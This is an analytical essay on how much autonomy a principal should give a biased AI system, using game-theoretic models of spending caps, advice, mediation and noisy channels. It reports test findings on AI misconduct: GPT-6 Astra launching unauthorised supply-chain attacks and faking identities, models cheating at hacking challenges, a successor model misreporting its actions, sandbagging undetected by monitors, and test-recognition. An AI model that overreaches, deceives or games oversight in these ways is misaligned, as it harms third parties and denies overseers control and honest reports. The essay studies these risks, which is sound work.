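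On the other hand, a more capable system should understand instructions better. If the manager tells a weak system to "get the most out of our advertising", it might maximise sales, while a stronger one would work out that a company normally wants profit. This helps only if the bias comes from a misunderstanding, and in the worked model it doesn't.

Developers also get better at training. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's improved alignment to changes ranging from the initial training data to the way the company later grades the model's behaviour. Such improvement comes from effort, perhaps including effort by AI systems that help with alignment research, and could stop if that effort stopped. Comparing two successive models can't separate the effect of better training from the effect of greater capability.

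### Wrong aims and random mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closest to measuring how bias changes with capability. They asked AI models each question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into squared bias and variance. Squared bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter. A system that overspends by 10 every quarter has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. One that overspends by 10 in half the quarters and underspends by 10 in the rest has no bias and a variance of 100.

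Under autonomy the manager loses 100 with either system. But the erratic system has no reason to distort what it tells her, so taking its advice is at least as good for her as giving it autonomy. If its mistakes are independent, she can ask it ten times and average the answers, which reduces her loss to 10. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers to science questions reduced the variance about as fast as theory predicts but did not change the bias. They note that averaging is seldom practical for actions in the world, because an agent can't usually go back and try again. So if AI errors become mostly random as capability grows, that is a reason to take AI systems' advice rather than give them autonomy.

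They compared models of different sizes from one family, Qwen3, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

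Bias fell with capability on these tasks, but the study measured the models' behaviour, and bias here means a tendency towards particular wrong answers, which needn't come from a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives on their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, that mistake would account for most of the error as the other parts shrink. The retailer's system has this flaw, so their results are little evidence about whether its bias would fall. The commercial models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, are also much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

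### From one model to the next

The best recent comparisons are between OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in order of release. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something very different in simulated security exercises. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes models attacking software outside the exercise by slipping malicious code into projects that other people rely on. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates at which models in an earlier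 set of AISI tests broke the rules of a hacking challenge to reach the answer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results of AISI's tests of whether models can take over a well-defended simulated company network.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in hacking challenges (AISI) | 11.4% | 12.6% | – | Conduct |
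| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | – | 48% | 0% | Conduct |
| Completing an unauthorised attack (AISI) | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% | Conduct and ability |
| Taking over the defended network (AISI) | – | No runs | Every completed run | Ability to do harm |

The cheating rates show no clear trend. GPT-5.4, the model before these, cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If the other models had about as many runs, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs. The cheating itself is also hard to interpret, because AISI found that models that admitted to an action often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

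AISI's attack figures count completed attacks, which require skill, so their steep rise may not reflect an equally steep rise in misalignment. If Sol had attempted attacks in 29% of runs and succeeded in about a fifth of those attempts, it would have completed attacks in about 6% of runs while being as inclined to attack as Astra. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since AISI reports that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities at a higher rate. GPT-5.5's rate of zero comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

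Some of Astra's behaviour even looks like an improvement. It often asked permission before attacking, which neither earlier model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. We can't tell from this whether its goals differed from its principal's or it pursued the assigned task too hard.

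OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on the company's own safety tests, and OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. These results again measure conduct, and without published rates it is hard to know how large the decline was.

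The decline came with a gain in capability. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping too early. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. In the worked model, laziness is like a negative bias and overreach like a positive one. If a system starts with a bias of −10 and training raises it by 15, it ends at 5, which is an improvement. If training raises it by 25, it ends at 15, and the principal is worse off than when the system was lazy.

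The shelved model also shows why a list of released models can be misleading. If a company withholds the models that fail its tests, its models will appear to improve steadily, even if training produces good and bad versions in no particular order.

### Why a better-behaved system can do more damage

A system's expected damage depends on how often it misbehaves and how much harm it can do when it misbehaves. The defended network illustrates the second factor. GPT-6 Astra typically needed about 43 hours and $429 to take it over, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its set-up made the task easier than intended. The result doesn't show that either model would attack anyone, but if one did, it could do far more harm than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large gain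 over Sol on a separate set of tests that use real software, although most of the medium and hard challenges were too difficult for both models.

We can work out how quickly misbehaviour would have to become rarer to keep autonomy worthwhile. Suppose again that, when the retailer's system controls the account, there is a small chance that it will spend the maximum whatever the facts are. As an adviser it has only its ordinary bias of $10,000. The maximum misses the right budget by an expected squared distance of L²/3, so if the chance of this failure is q,

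loss from autonomy = (1 − q)b² + qL²/3.

The loss from advice grows only in proportion to L, so the manager should switch to advice at a lower failure rate as the range widens. The last column gives the number of failure-free tests she would need to be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below that threshold.

| Range | Failure rate above which advice is better | Failure-free tests needed |
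|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6.4% | 45 |
| $1 million | 0.96% | about 310 |
| $10 million | 0.10% | about 3,000 |

Suppose a system fails 5% of the time on quarterly budgets. The manager loses about 262 under autonomy and 308 with advice, so she should let it decide. Its successor fails only 2% of the time, and she uses it for the $1 million product launch. Her loss is now about 6,800 under autonomy and 3,300 with advice. Although the successor fails less often, she should give it less autonomy on the launch than its predecessor had on the quarterly budget. A spending cap would limit the damage. For autonomy to keep its advantage over advice, the failure rate must fall roughly tenfold each time the range grows tenfold.

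Accidents in 2026 fit this pattern but can't establish it. AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have contained them. These incidents show what such agents can do when containment fails, but we can't work out a failure rate from their number alone, because it also depends on how many agents the companies ran and how carefully they looked for incidents.

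### Tests that a model can recognise

A system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If its successor recognises 95% but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the successor behaves no better in real tasks. The ability to recognise tests probably improves with capability, so misalignment would appear to fall as systems become more capable even if it stayed constant. The failure-free tests in the table would then be much weaker evidence.

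The tests can also overstate misalignment, because a model that thinks a target is fake may be more likely to attack it. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its attack tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it believed the action was harmless, which was true in the simulation. The 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use, though AISI thinks Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

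OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and counts only what appears there. The system card for Astra (OpenAI, 2026) separates reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, which gives monitors less to examine. Under adversarial testing, Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected by monitors built to catch this. A low count of such reasoning is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than the same count would have been about Sol.

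### What this says about the exponent

Harder problems favour autonomy only if p, the exponent that links bias to the range, is below one. None of these studies estimates p, so we don't know whether it is. Hägele and colleagues measure how bias falls as models grow, but they keep the questions the same, so their slopes show how bias changes as models learn more about a fixed problem. OpenAI and AISI count how often a model crosses a line, but it could do so less often even as its aims moved further from its principal's.

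To estimate the exponent p, researchers could give AI systems decisions of many sizes where the principal's best action is known, and measure how far each system consistently misses it in one direction. If they plotted that distance against the range on logarithmic scales, the slope would be p. This would work well for budgets, but a software project has no obvious unit for either the distance or the range. The systems would also have to be unable to tell the test from real work.

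Until someone does this, the evidence is compatible with an exponent above or below one. It also gives a reason to doubt that successive models will keep the same bias, because behaviour on a single test has changed a great deal between versions, in both directions. If the retailer replaces its system, the manager shouldn't assume that the new one will also overspend by $10,000.

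## Does alignment investment make discretion more worthwhile?

The retailer could pay the developers to retrain its next system on profit instead of revenue, or to test it to give the manager a better idea of how much it overspends. Both are forms of *alignment investment*, meaning spending that lowers the AI's bias or the principal's uncertainty about that bias.

Alignment and autonomy are *complements* if each raises the return to the other, and *substitutes* if each lowers it. In the worked model, they are complements when the alternative to autonomy is not using the AI at all. When the alternative is asking the AI for advice, better alignment strengthens the case for autonomy only up to a point, and then weakens it.

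### What a smaller bias is worth

The value of a small reduction in bias is the rate at which the manager's loss falls as b falls. It depends on the arrangement:

- deciding alone: 0
- full autonomy: 2b
- the best cap: 2b − 4b²/L
- advice with many messages: about L/3

A manager who decides alone ignores the system, so its bias makes no difference to her. Under full autonomy the loss is b², where b is the system's bias, so the first reductions in bias help the most. Cutting the bias from 10 to 9 reduces the loss by 19, while cutting it from 2 to 1 reduces the loss by 3.

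Under a cap, the return to alignment is 2b multiplied by 1 − 2b/L, the share of cases in which the system chooses freely. In the other cases the system sets the budget at the cap, and would still do so if its bias were slightly smaller. The share grows with the range L, so harder problems raise the return to alignment under a cap. For a system with a bias of 4, the return is 2.7 per unit when L is 12 and 5.3 when L is 24. Under full autonomy it is 8 for both values of L.

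With advice, the loss is roughly bL/3, so each unit of bias costs the manager about L/3 however small the bias already is.

The next table shows the losses for a decision with a range of $120,000, where one unit is $10,000 and L is 12.

| Bias (b) | Deciding alone | Advice | Full autonomy | Best cap | Advantage of full autonomy over advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 11.1 | −13 |
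| 4 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 8.9 | −4 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

If the manager can choose only between full autonomy and deciding alone, reducing the bias from 5 to 4 doesn't help her, because she would still lose 16 with autonomy and only 12 by deciding alone. The next reduction, from 4 to 3, makes autonomy worthwhile. If she can set a cap, even the first reduction helps, because she was already giving the system some discretion.

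The last column rises, stays at exactly 3 where the system has two credible messages, and then falls towards zero. With two messages the loss from advice is b² + L²/48, so reducing the bias lowers the loss equally under advice and autonomy. Below a bias of 1 the system can use a third message, then a fourth, and the loss falls faster under advice. Reducing the bias from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the loss by 1.6 under advice but only 0.24 under autonomy.

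Near-perfect alignment therefore makes advice almost as good as autonomy. Suppose, as before, that giving up control carries a fixed cost of 1 for the risk of a malfunction. The manager should then decide alone at a bias of 4, grant full autonomy at 0.5, and keep control but take advice at 0.1, where autonomy's advantage of 0.39 is less than the cost. If the work that lowered the bias also made malfunctions rarer, the cost would fall and she might still prefer autonomy at 0.1.

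### Advisers need more alignment

The worked model implies that a company has more reason to spend on alignment if it keeps a person in charge, even though people often treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard against a misaligned system. In the $1 million product launch, reducing the bias from $10,000 to $9,000 lowers the manager's loss by about 3 if she takes advice and by 0.19 if the system has autonomy.

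Take the $120,000 decision again, with a bias of 5, and suppose each unit of bias costs 2 to remove, measured in the same units as the loss. If the AI has full autonomy, the manager should reduce the bias only to 1, because reducing it further would cost more than it saves. She spends 8 and loses 1, for a total of 9. If company policy requires a person to set the budget, she should remove the bias completely, spending 10 and losing nothing. Without the investment, she would lose 12.

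A small change in the cost of alignment can also switch a manager from keeping a decision to granting full autonomy. Suppose the bias starts at 5 and these are her only two options. If removing a unit of bias costs more than about 2.8, she should leave the bias as it is and decide alone. If it costs slightly less, she should reduce the bias to about 1.4 and hand over the decision. Reducing the bias benefits her only if she grants autonomy, which isn't worthwhile until the bias is much smaller. The gain from a small first reduction is therefore a poor guide to the value of a large one.

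Even with caps, the best plan still jumps at a price of about 2.7, from keeping a bias of 5 under a cap of 7 to reducing the bias to 2 and raising the cap to 10.

### When the manager doesn't know the bias

Let us return to the quarterly advertising budget, with a range of 100 in thousands of dollars. The manager has been told that a new system overspends by 10 on average, but it might overspend by 0 or by 20, with equal chances. Under full autonomy her expected loss is the average of 0 and 400, which is 200, compared with 100 for a system that always overspends by 10. In general,

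expected loss from full autonomy = (mean bias)² + variance of the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues call a low variance in the bias *interpretability*. AI researchers normally use the word for the study of a model's internal workings, but here it also covers behavioural tests, since both can narrow down what the bias might be. A training method gives the designer a mean bias and a variance. Under full autonomy, a one-unit fall in squared mean bias offsets a one-unit rise in variance for her.

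A cap changes this. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if every possible bias is small enough, the manager's best permission is still a single cap at

L − √((mean bias)² + variance).

This is the earlier rule, L − b, with a typical bias size in place of the known bias. For the new system, the cap is about $86,000, and the manager's loss falls from 200 to about 154. Asking the system for its bias wouldn't help because, as with sandbagging, it would give whichever answer led to the loosest cap. The result assumes that no possible bias exceeds the cap.

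Mean alignment and interpretability can therefore substitute for each other in setting the cap. If one system has a bias of exactly 20, and another has a three-quarters chance of no bias and a one-quarter chance of a bias of 40, the sum under the square root is 400 for both. Both should have a cap of $80,000, although the manager's loss is 293 with the first system and 240 with the second.

However, they are complements in value. The table shows the manager's loss under the best cap, first when she knows the bias exactly and then when it is equally likely to be 10 higher or 10 lower.

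| Mean bias | Loss if the bias is known | Loss if it may be 10 higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 154.5 |
| 30 | 540 | 549.2 |
| 40 | 746.7 | 726.0 |

Removing the uncertainty saves about 68 when the mean bias is 10, but only about 9 when it is 30. Under full autonomy it would save 100 in both cases. The less biased system has a looser cap, so the manager has more reason to care how it will use its freedom. Likewise, reducing the mean from 30 to 10 saves more if she knows the bias (453) than if she doesn't (395). Bergemann and colleagues prove this complementarity for any bias that varies symmetrically around its mean, as long as their condition on the cap holds and the shape of the variation stays the same.

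In the last row, uncertainty helps the manager. Her cap is about $59,000, so a system with a bias of 50 can choose freely only when the right budget is below about $9,000. Under the same cap, her loss is about 122 higher with that system than with one whose bias is 40, and about 165 lower with one whose bias is 30. The cap limits the harm when the bias turns out high, while she keeps most of the benefit when it turns out low. More variance helps whenever the best cap is less than twice the mean bias.

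She still has good reason to investigate her system. The last row compares a system whose bias is certainly 40 with one whose bias might be 30 or 50. If she could learn which, she would set a cap of 70 or 50 respectively, and her average loss would fall from 726 to about 687. When the principal sets permissions, learning the bias can't make her worse off, because she could always ignore what she learned.

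The cap also affects which training method a developer should choose. Some methods may lower the average bias but make the remaining failures harder to predict. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical set of such methods. If we apply their example to the retailer, a developer who expected full autonomy would choose a mean bias of about $31,000 with a standard deviation of $11,000. A developer who expected the best cap would accept a standard deviation of about $20,000 to reduce the mean to $28,000.

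These results don't cover a small chance of extreme misalignment. Even a 1% chance that the system will overspend by the whole $100,000 violates the condition on the cap. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a more adversarial case where the designer doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or hurt. The designer limits the damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion.

### When knowing the bias makes advice worse

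Uncertainty about the bias can help much more when the system gives advice. Ottaviani's draft *The Economics of Advice* (2000), written with financial advisers in mind, considers an adviser equally likely to be biased upwards or downwards. The retailer's system might, for instance, overspend by 10 if its developers trained it on revenue and underspend by 10 if they trained it to avoid waste.

In Ottaviani's equilibrium, the system recommends the budget it wants, within limits of 10 and 90, and the manager follows the recommendation. If it recommends 60, the right budget is equally likely to be 50 or 70, so her best guess is 60 and she has no reason to adjust it. The system expects her to follow its advice, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Her loss is about 87, which is lower than the 100 she would lose under full autonomy and equal to her loss under the best permissions she could set.

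Now suppose she learns that the system is biased upwards. She can no longer trust exact figures, so the system can again report only "low" or "high", and her loss is 308. Knowing the direction of the bias more than triples her loss from relying on advice. It doesn't improve her permissions either, because a cap of 90 on a system with a known upward bias also gives a loss of 87.

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find something similar when they compare advisers who must disclose their bias with advisers who need not. In many cases both the adviser and the decision-maker do better without disclosure, because hiding the bias lets a more biased adviser communicate more precisely.

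In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) extend Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain. Unlike Dessein, they find that a decision-maker can prefer to ask for advice and keep control. This doesn't mean uncertainty generally favours advice. In Ottaviani's example, the upward and downward biases cancel exactly. If upward bias were more likely, the manager would discount the exact figures a little, and the system would start to exaggerate again. Ottaviani conjectures but doesn't prove that delegation still beats advice when the bias is small and positive on average.

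The balanced case would need an AI system about as likely to be too timid as too eager. That is conceivable, since developers have to guard against both unfinished tasks and overreach, but someone who knows that a system was trained to increase revenue can usually guess which way it is biased. Research that reveals an AI's bias is probably safest to rely on when the principal can use the findings to set permissions or correct the bias. If she can only reinterpret the system's advice, the system may respond by telling her less.

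### Could more capable AI make alignment cheaper?

So far we have assumed that the price of alignment is fixed. But if capable AI systems can do alignment research, growing capability might lower that price, and the retailer could then both reduce the AI's bias and give it more autonomy.

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open AI models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and shared the results. The agents were not allowed to train the small models to copy a stronger one,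 and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced a model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original and perfect scores, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues take the result as a reason to have AI find promising methods that people then refine.

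An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. The difference per project is smaller. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. But the agents' cost also includes testing, which the researcher's doesn't.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. As capability grows, each generation of AI might be able to help align the next. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

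Chen and colleagues didn't compare weaker and stronger agents on the same failures, so their results don't show how the effort needed for alignment changes as AI becomes more capable. They also chose failures that researchers already know how to measure, and didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to appear only in work lasting days, where each experiment takes much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, even with AI doing the research.

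A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hardest parts of alignment research lack clear tests of success. Someone has to judge whether a model that behaves well in an experiment will also behave well when it matters, and human judgement about this may be systematically wrong. If developers train the AI systems doing this research to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the systems weren't trying to sabotage the work.

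Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence from many studies. Averaging ten tests of a system's bias helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If the tests all share the same error, perhaps because copies of one model designed them, the average is no more accurate than a single test. A manager who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would greatly overestimate how well she understood the system.

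Such mistakes are harmful because she gives a system more discretion when she believes it is better aligned. If the retailer's system has a bias of $40,000, she should cap its spending at $60,000, and her loss is 747. Suppose automated researchers retrain it and report that the bias has fallen to $10,000, so she raises the cap to $90,000. If the bias hasn't actually changed, her loss rises to 1,017, which is worse than before the retraining or if she decided alone. She gains from the retraining only if the true bias has fallen below about $33,000.

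## Can mediation or several rounds of talk narrow the advantage of autonomy?

Instead of retraining the system to reduce its bias, the manager could get better advice by changing how they communicate, for example by talking in several rounds or through a neutral third party. This narrows autonomy's advantage only slightly when the bias is small relative to the range, but the best mediated advice is better than full autonomy when the bias is between a quarter and half of the range. The manager can usually gain more, though, by ruling out some of her own options before she asks for advice.

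### Losing messages on purpose

For the quarterly budget, with a range of 100 and a bias of 10, the system could credibly say only "low" or "high", and the manager lost 308. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that she can lose less if some of the system's messages fail to reach her. One of the paper's examples has the same relative bias as the retailer's system, so it applies directly.

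The system stays silent if θ is below 4, says "middle" if θ is between 4 and 32, and says "high" if θ is above 32. The channel loses one message in 126 at random, and the manager can't tell a lost message from deliberate silence. Silence usually means that the right budget is tiny, but occasionally a message about a much larger budget has been lost. Her best guess after silence is therefore 10 rather than 2. She responds to "middle" with 18 and to "high" with 66.

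The system has no reason to distort these messages. When θ is 4, it wants a budget of 14, halfway between 10 and 18. When θ is 32, it wants 42, halfway between 18 and 66. With a perfect channel, the manager would respond to silence with a budget of 2, and the system would say "middle" for any θ above zero, because 18 would be closer than 2 to the budget it wanted. The noise raises the budget that follows silence from 2 to 10, so the system gains less by exaggerating a low figure.

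With the noisy channel, the manager's loss falls from 308 to 300. It would be 280 if she received the finer messages and none were lost. If one in 126 were lost but she always knew when a message was missing, her loss would be 285. Because she doesn't know, it is 300. The system's loss also falls by 8, so both sides should agree to the noisy channel if they do so before the system learns θ. A system that asked for the channel afterwards might reveal something about θ by asking.

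Blume and colleagues trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which one person can reach another only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver doesn't know whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have been useless.

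Noise can also make advice from a badly biased system useful. Suppose the range is $120,000 and the bias is $40,000, so advice without noise is worthless. With noise, the system sends an alert whenever the right budget is above about $13,000, and the channel loses 5 alerts in every 32. The manager sets a budget of about $67,000 if she receives an alert and $40,000 if she doesn't. With budgets measured in units of $10,000, her loss falls from 12 to 10.67.

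Blume and colleagues find that any amount of noise is better than none when the bias is between a quarter and half of the range. With smaller biases, too much noise is worse than none, and at a few exact values, such as an eighth of the range, no noise is best. If the system turned out to have no bias, losing one message in 126 would add about 7 to a loss that could have been zero.

### A conversation in two stages

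Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, improve advice without a faulty channel. In their model, the expert and the decision-maker meet face to face, and the expert then sends a written report. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, the slides for a game theory course at MIT, works through an example that again has the same relative bias as the retailer's system:

1. The system says whether θ is above or below 20. If it says "below", the manager sets a budget of 10.
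2. If it says "above", the two of them hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
3. If the lottery succeeds, the system also says whether θ is above or below 40, and the manager sets 70 or 30. If the lottery fails, she learns nothing more and sets 60.

Suppose θ is exactly 20, so the system wants a budget of 30. If it says "below", it gets 10, a squared error of 400. If it says "above", it has a 5/9 chance of getting exactly 30 and a 4/9 chance of getting 60, a squared error of 900. The expected loss is 400 either way. For any lower θ, the system prefers to say "below", because saying "above" risks a budget of 60, far more than it wants. The manager's loss is 300, the same as with the noisy channel.

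The manager and the system can run the lottery without anyone else. Each could name a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They then add the two numbers and subtract 9 if the total is 9 or more. The lottery succeeds if the result is 4 or less. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't change the odds.

The conversation is fragile because it depends on the manager ignoring the system after a failed lottery, even though both sides would gain from talking further. At that point she knows that θ is between 20 and 100, a range wide enough for another round of informative advice. But if the system expects her to listen, failure no longer deters it from saying "above".

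The scheme also relies on the system especially disliking large errors. If both sides minded errors only in proportion to their size, the lottery would have to fail two thirds of the time, and the manager's average error would be $15,000, compared with $14,500 under plain advice. Blume and colleagues say that noise can still help in that case. It is hard to know which assumption suits an AI system, so the noisy channel is probably safer than the lottery.

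### The best a mediator can do

Under *mediation*, a neutral third party hears the AI and passes a non-binding recommendation to the principal. The lower bound on the loss from plain advice applies here too, and Goltsman and colleagues show that the best mediator reaches it for any bias up to half the range:

loss from the best mediation = b(L−b)/3.

This is the first part of the formula for plain advice, so the second part, (L/N − 2bN)²/12, is the amount by which a good mediator reduces the loss.

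A mediator helps only if it sometimes chooses a recommendation at random. One that only passed on the system's reports, or made them vaguer, would add nothing, because the system could have made them vaguer itself. For the quarterly budget, one of the best mediators works just like the noisy channel. With probability 1/126 it recommends 10 whatever the system has reported, and otherwise it recommends 10, 18 or 66 depending on the report. The manager is free to ignore the recommendation but has no reason to, because each one is her best guess given that she has received it.

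Goltsman and colleagues also show that a mediator does as well as possible if and only if the system gets exactly the budget it wants when θ is zero. The retailer's system wants 10 when θ is zero and gets 10 from both the noisy channel and the two-stage conversation, so neither can be improved.

A conversation of limited length can pass this test without a mediator only if the bias is at most L/8. Suppose the bias is 10 and the range is 60, so L/8 is 7.5. To pass, the conversation must lead the manager to set a budget of 10 when θ is zero. Without a mediator, only the lowest values of θ can lead to that budget, and they must average 10, so they run from 0 to 20. When θ is just under 20, the system wants nearly 30 but gets 10. If it pretended that θ was above 20, the manager would set a budget between 20 and 40, and the system would prefer any budget in that range to 10. A mediator can avoid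 this problem by occasionally recommending 10 when θ is high, so that fewer low values are needed to bring the average to 10.

For biases between L/8 and about 0.354L, Krishna and Morgan describe a different conversation that still improves on plain advice. Wolitzky knows of no informative conversation without a mediator for larger biases. Goltsman and colleagues couldn't rule out that a conversation with no fixed length limit could do as well as a mediator.

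The next table gives the losses for the $120,000 decision, in units of $10,000. If the manager decided alone, she would lose 12 in every row.

| Bias (b) | Plain advice | Best mediation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.67 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 11.67 | 25 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

When b is between L/4 and L/2, mediation is better than both full autonomy and the manager deciding alone, even though plain advice carries no information there. The earlier finding that advice is never the best of the three arrangements therefore applies only to plain advice. The gain over deciding alone is largest at b = L/4, where mediation reduces the manager's loss by a quarter.

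A spending cap is still better than mediation. With a bias of 4, the best cap gives a loss of 8.9. But a cap works only if the manager can promise not to overrule the system's choices within it. A mediator's recommendation needs no such promise, so mediation is most useful to a manager who can't give up the final decision and whose system is fairly badly biased.

### Why better talk doesn't keep up with a wider gap

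If the bias stays fixed while the range grows, the mediated loss approaches bL/3, as does the loss from plain advice. Once plain advice is informative, mediation reduces the loss by at most b²/3, however wide the range becomes. For the $1 million product launch, with a bias of one unit ($10,000), the best mediator would reduce the manager's loss from 33.01 to 33.00, compared with a loss of 1 under autonomy.

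Mediation matters more if the bias grows faster than the range. When the range doubled from 12 to 24 and the bias rose from 2 to 8, the manager lost 48 by deciding alone and 64 under full autonomy. With the best mediator, she would lose 42.7. If the range doubled and the bias quadrupled again, even the best mediator would not help.

These results assume that every θ in the range is equally likely. Goltsman and colleagues say they can extend some of their findings on mediation to one wider class of distributions. Blume and colleagues find that noise also makes communication possible at somewhat larger biases under more general preferences, although the sender doesn't always benefit.

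### What a noisy channel would need

Blume, Krishna and their co-authors write about people, not AI systems. Wolitzky, who comes closest to a technical design, describes mediation as equivalent to designing a system that adds noise to the sender's message. For an AI adviser, that system could be a short program that randomly discards some of the adviser's messages.

Message logs and repeat sending, both ordinary features of software, would each stop it from working. If the manager could check a log of discarded messages before setting the budget, she would know when the system had deliberately stayed silent. She would then respond to that silence with a budget of 2, and the system would go back to exaggerating. If the system could send every message twice, the chance of a message being lost entirely would fall from 1 in 126 to about 1 in 16,000, and the noise would have almost no effect.

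Companies have good reasons to keep complete records of what their AI systems report and to want warnings to arrive, so a manager who could reduce her loss only from 308 to 300 would probably do better to keep the reliable channel. The case for an unreliable channel is stronger for the system with the $40,000 bias, but she would have to let about one alert in six go missing.

### Mediators with aims of their own

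A neutral mediator has to keep blurring the messages even though the manager would rather see the originals once the system has sent them. A biased intermediary may have its own reasons to blur them.

Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. Citing work by Ivanov and by Ambrus and co-authors, Liang explains that the minister can do better this way than with direct advice if the senior official's bias is opposite to the junior's. The senior official filters the reports for his own benefit, so the junior gains less by distorting them. In the retailer's case, the intermediary might be a finance tool biased towards budgets that are too low. Such an intermediary can't do better than the best neutral mediator, because a neutral mediator could copy whatever it does.

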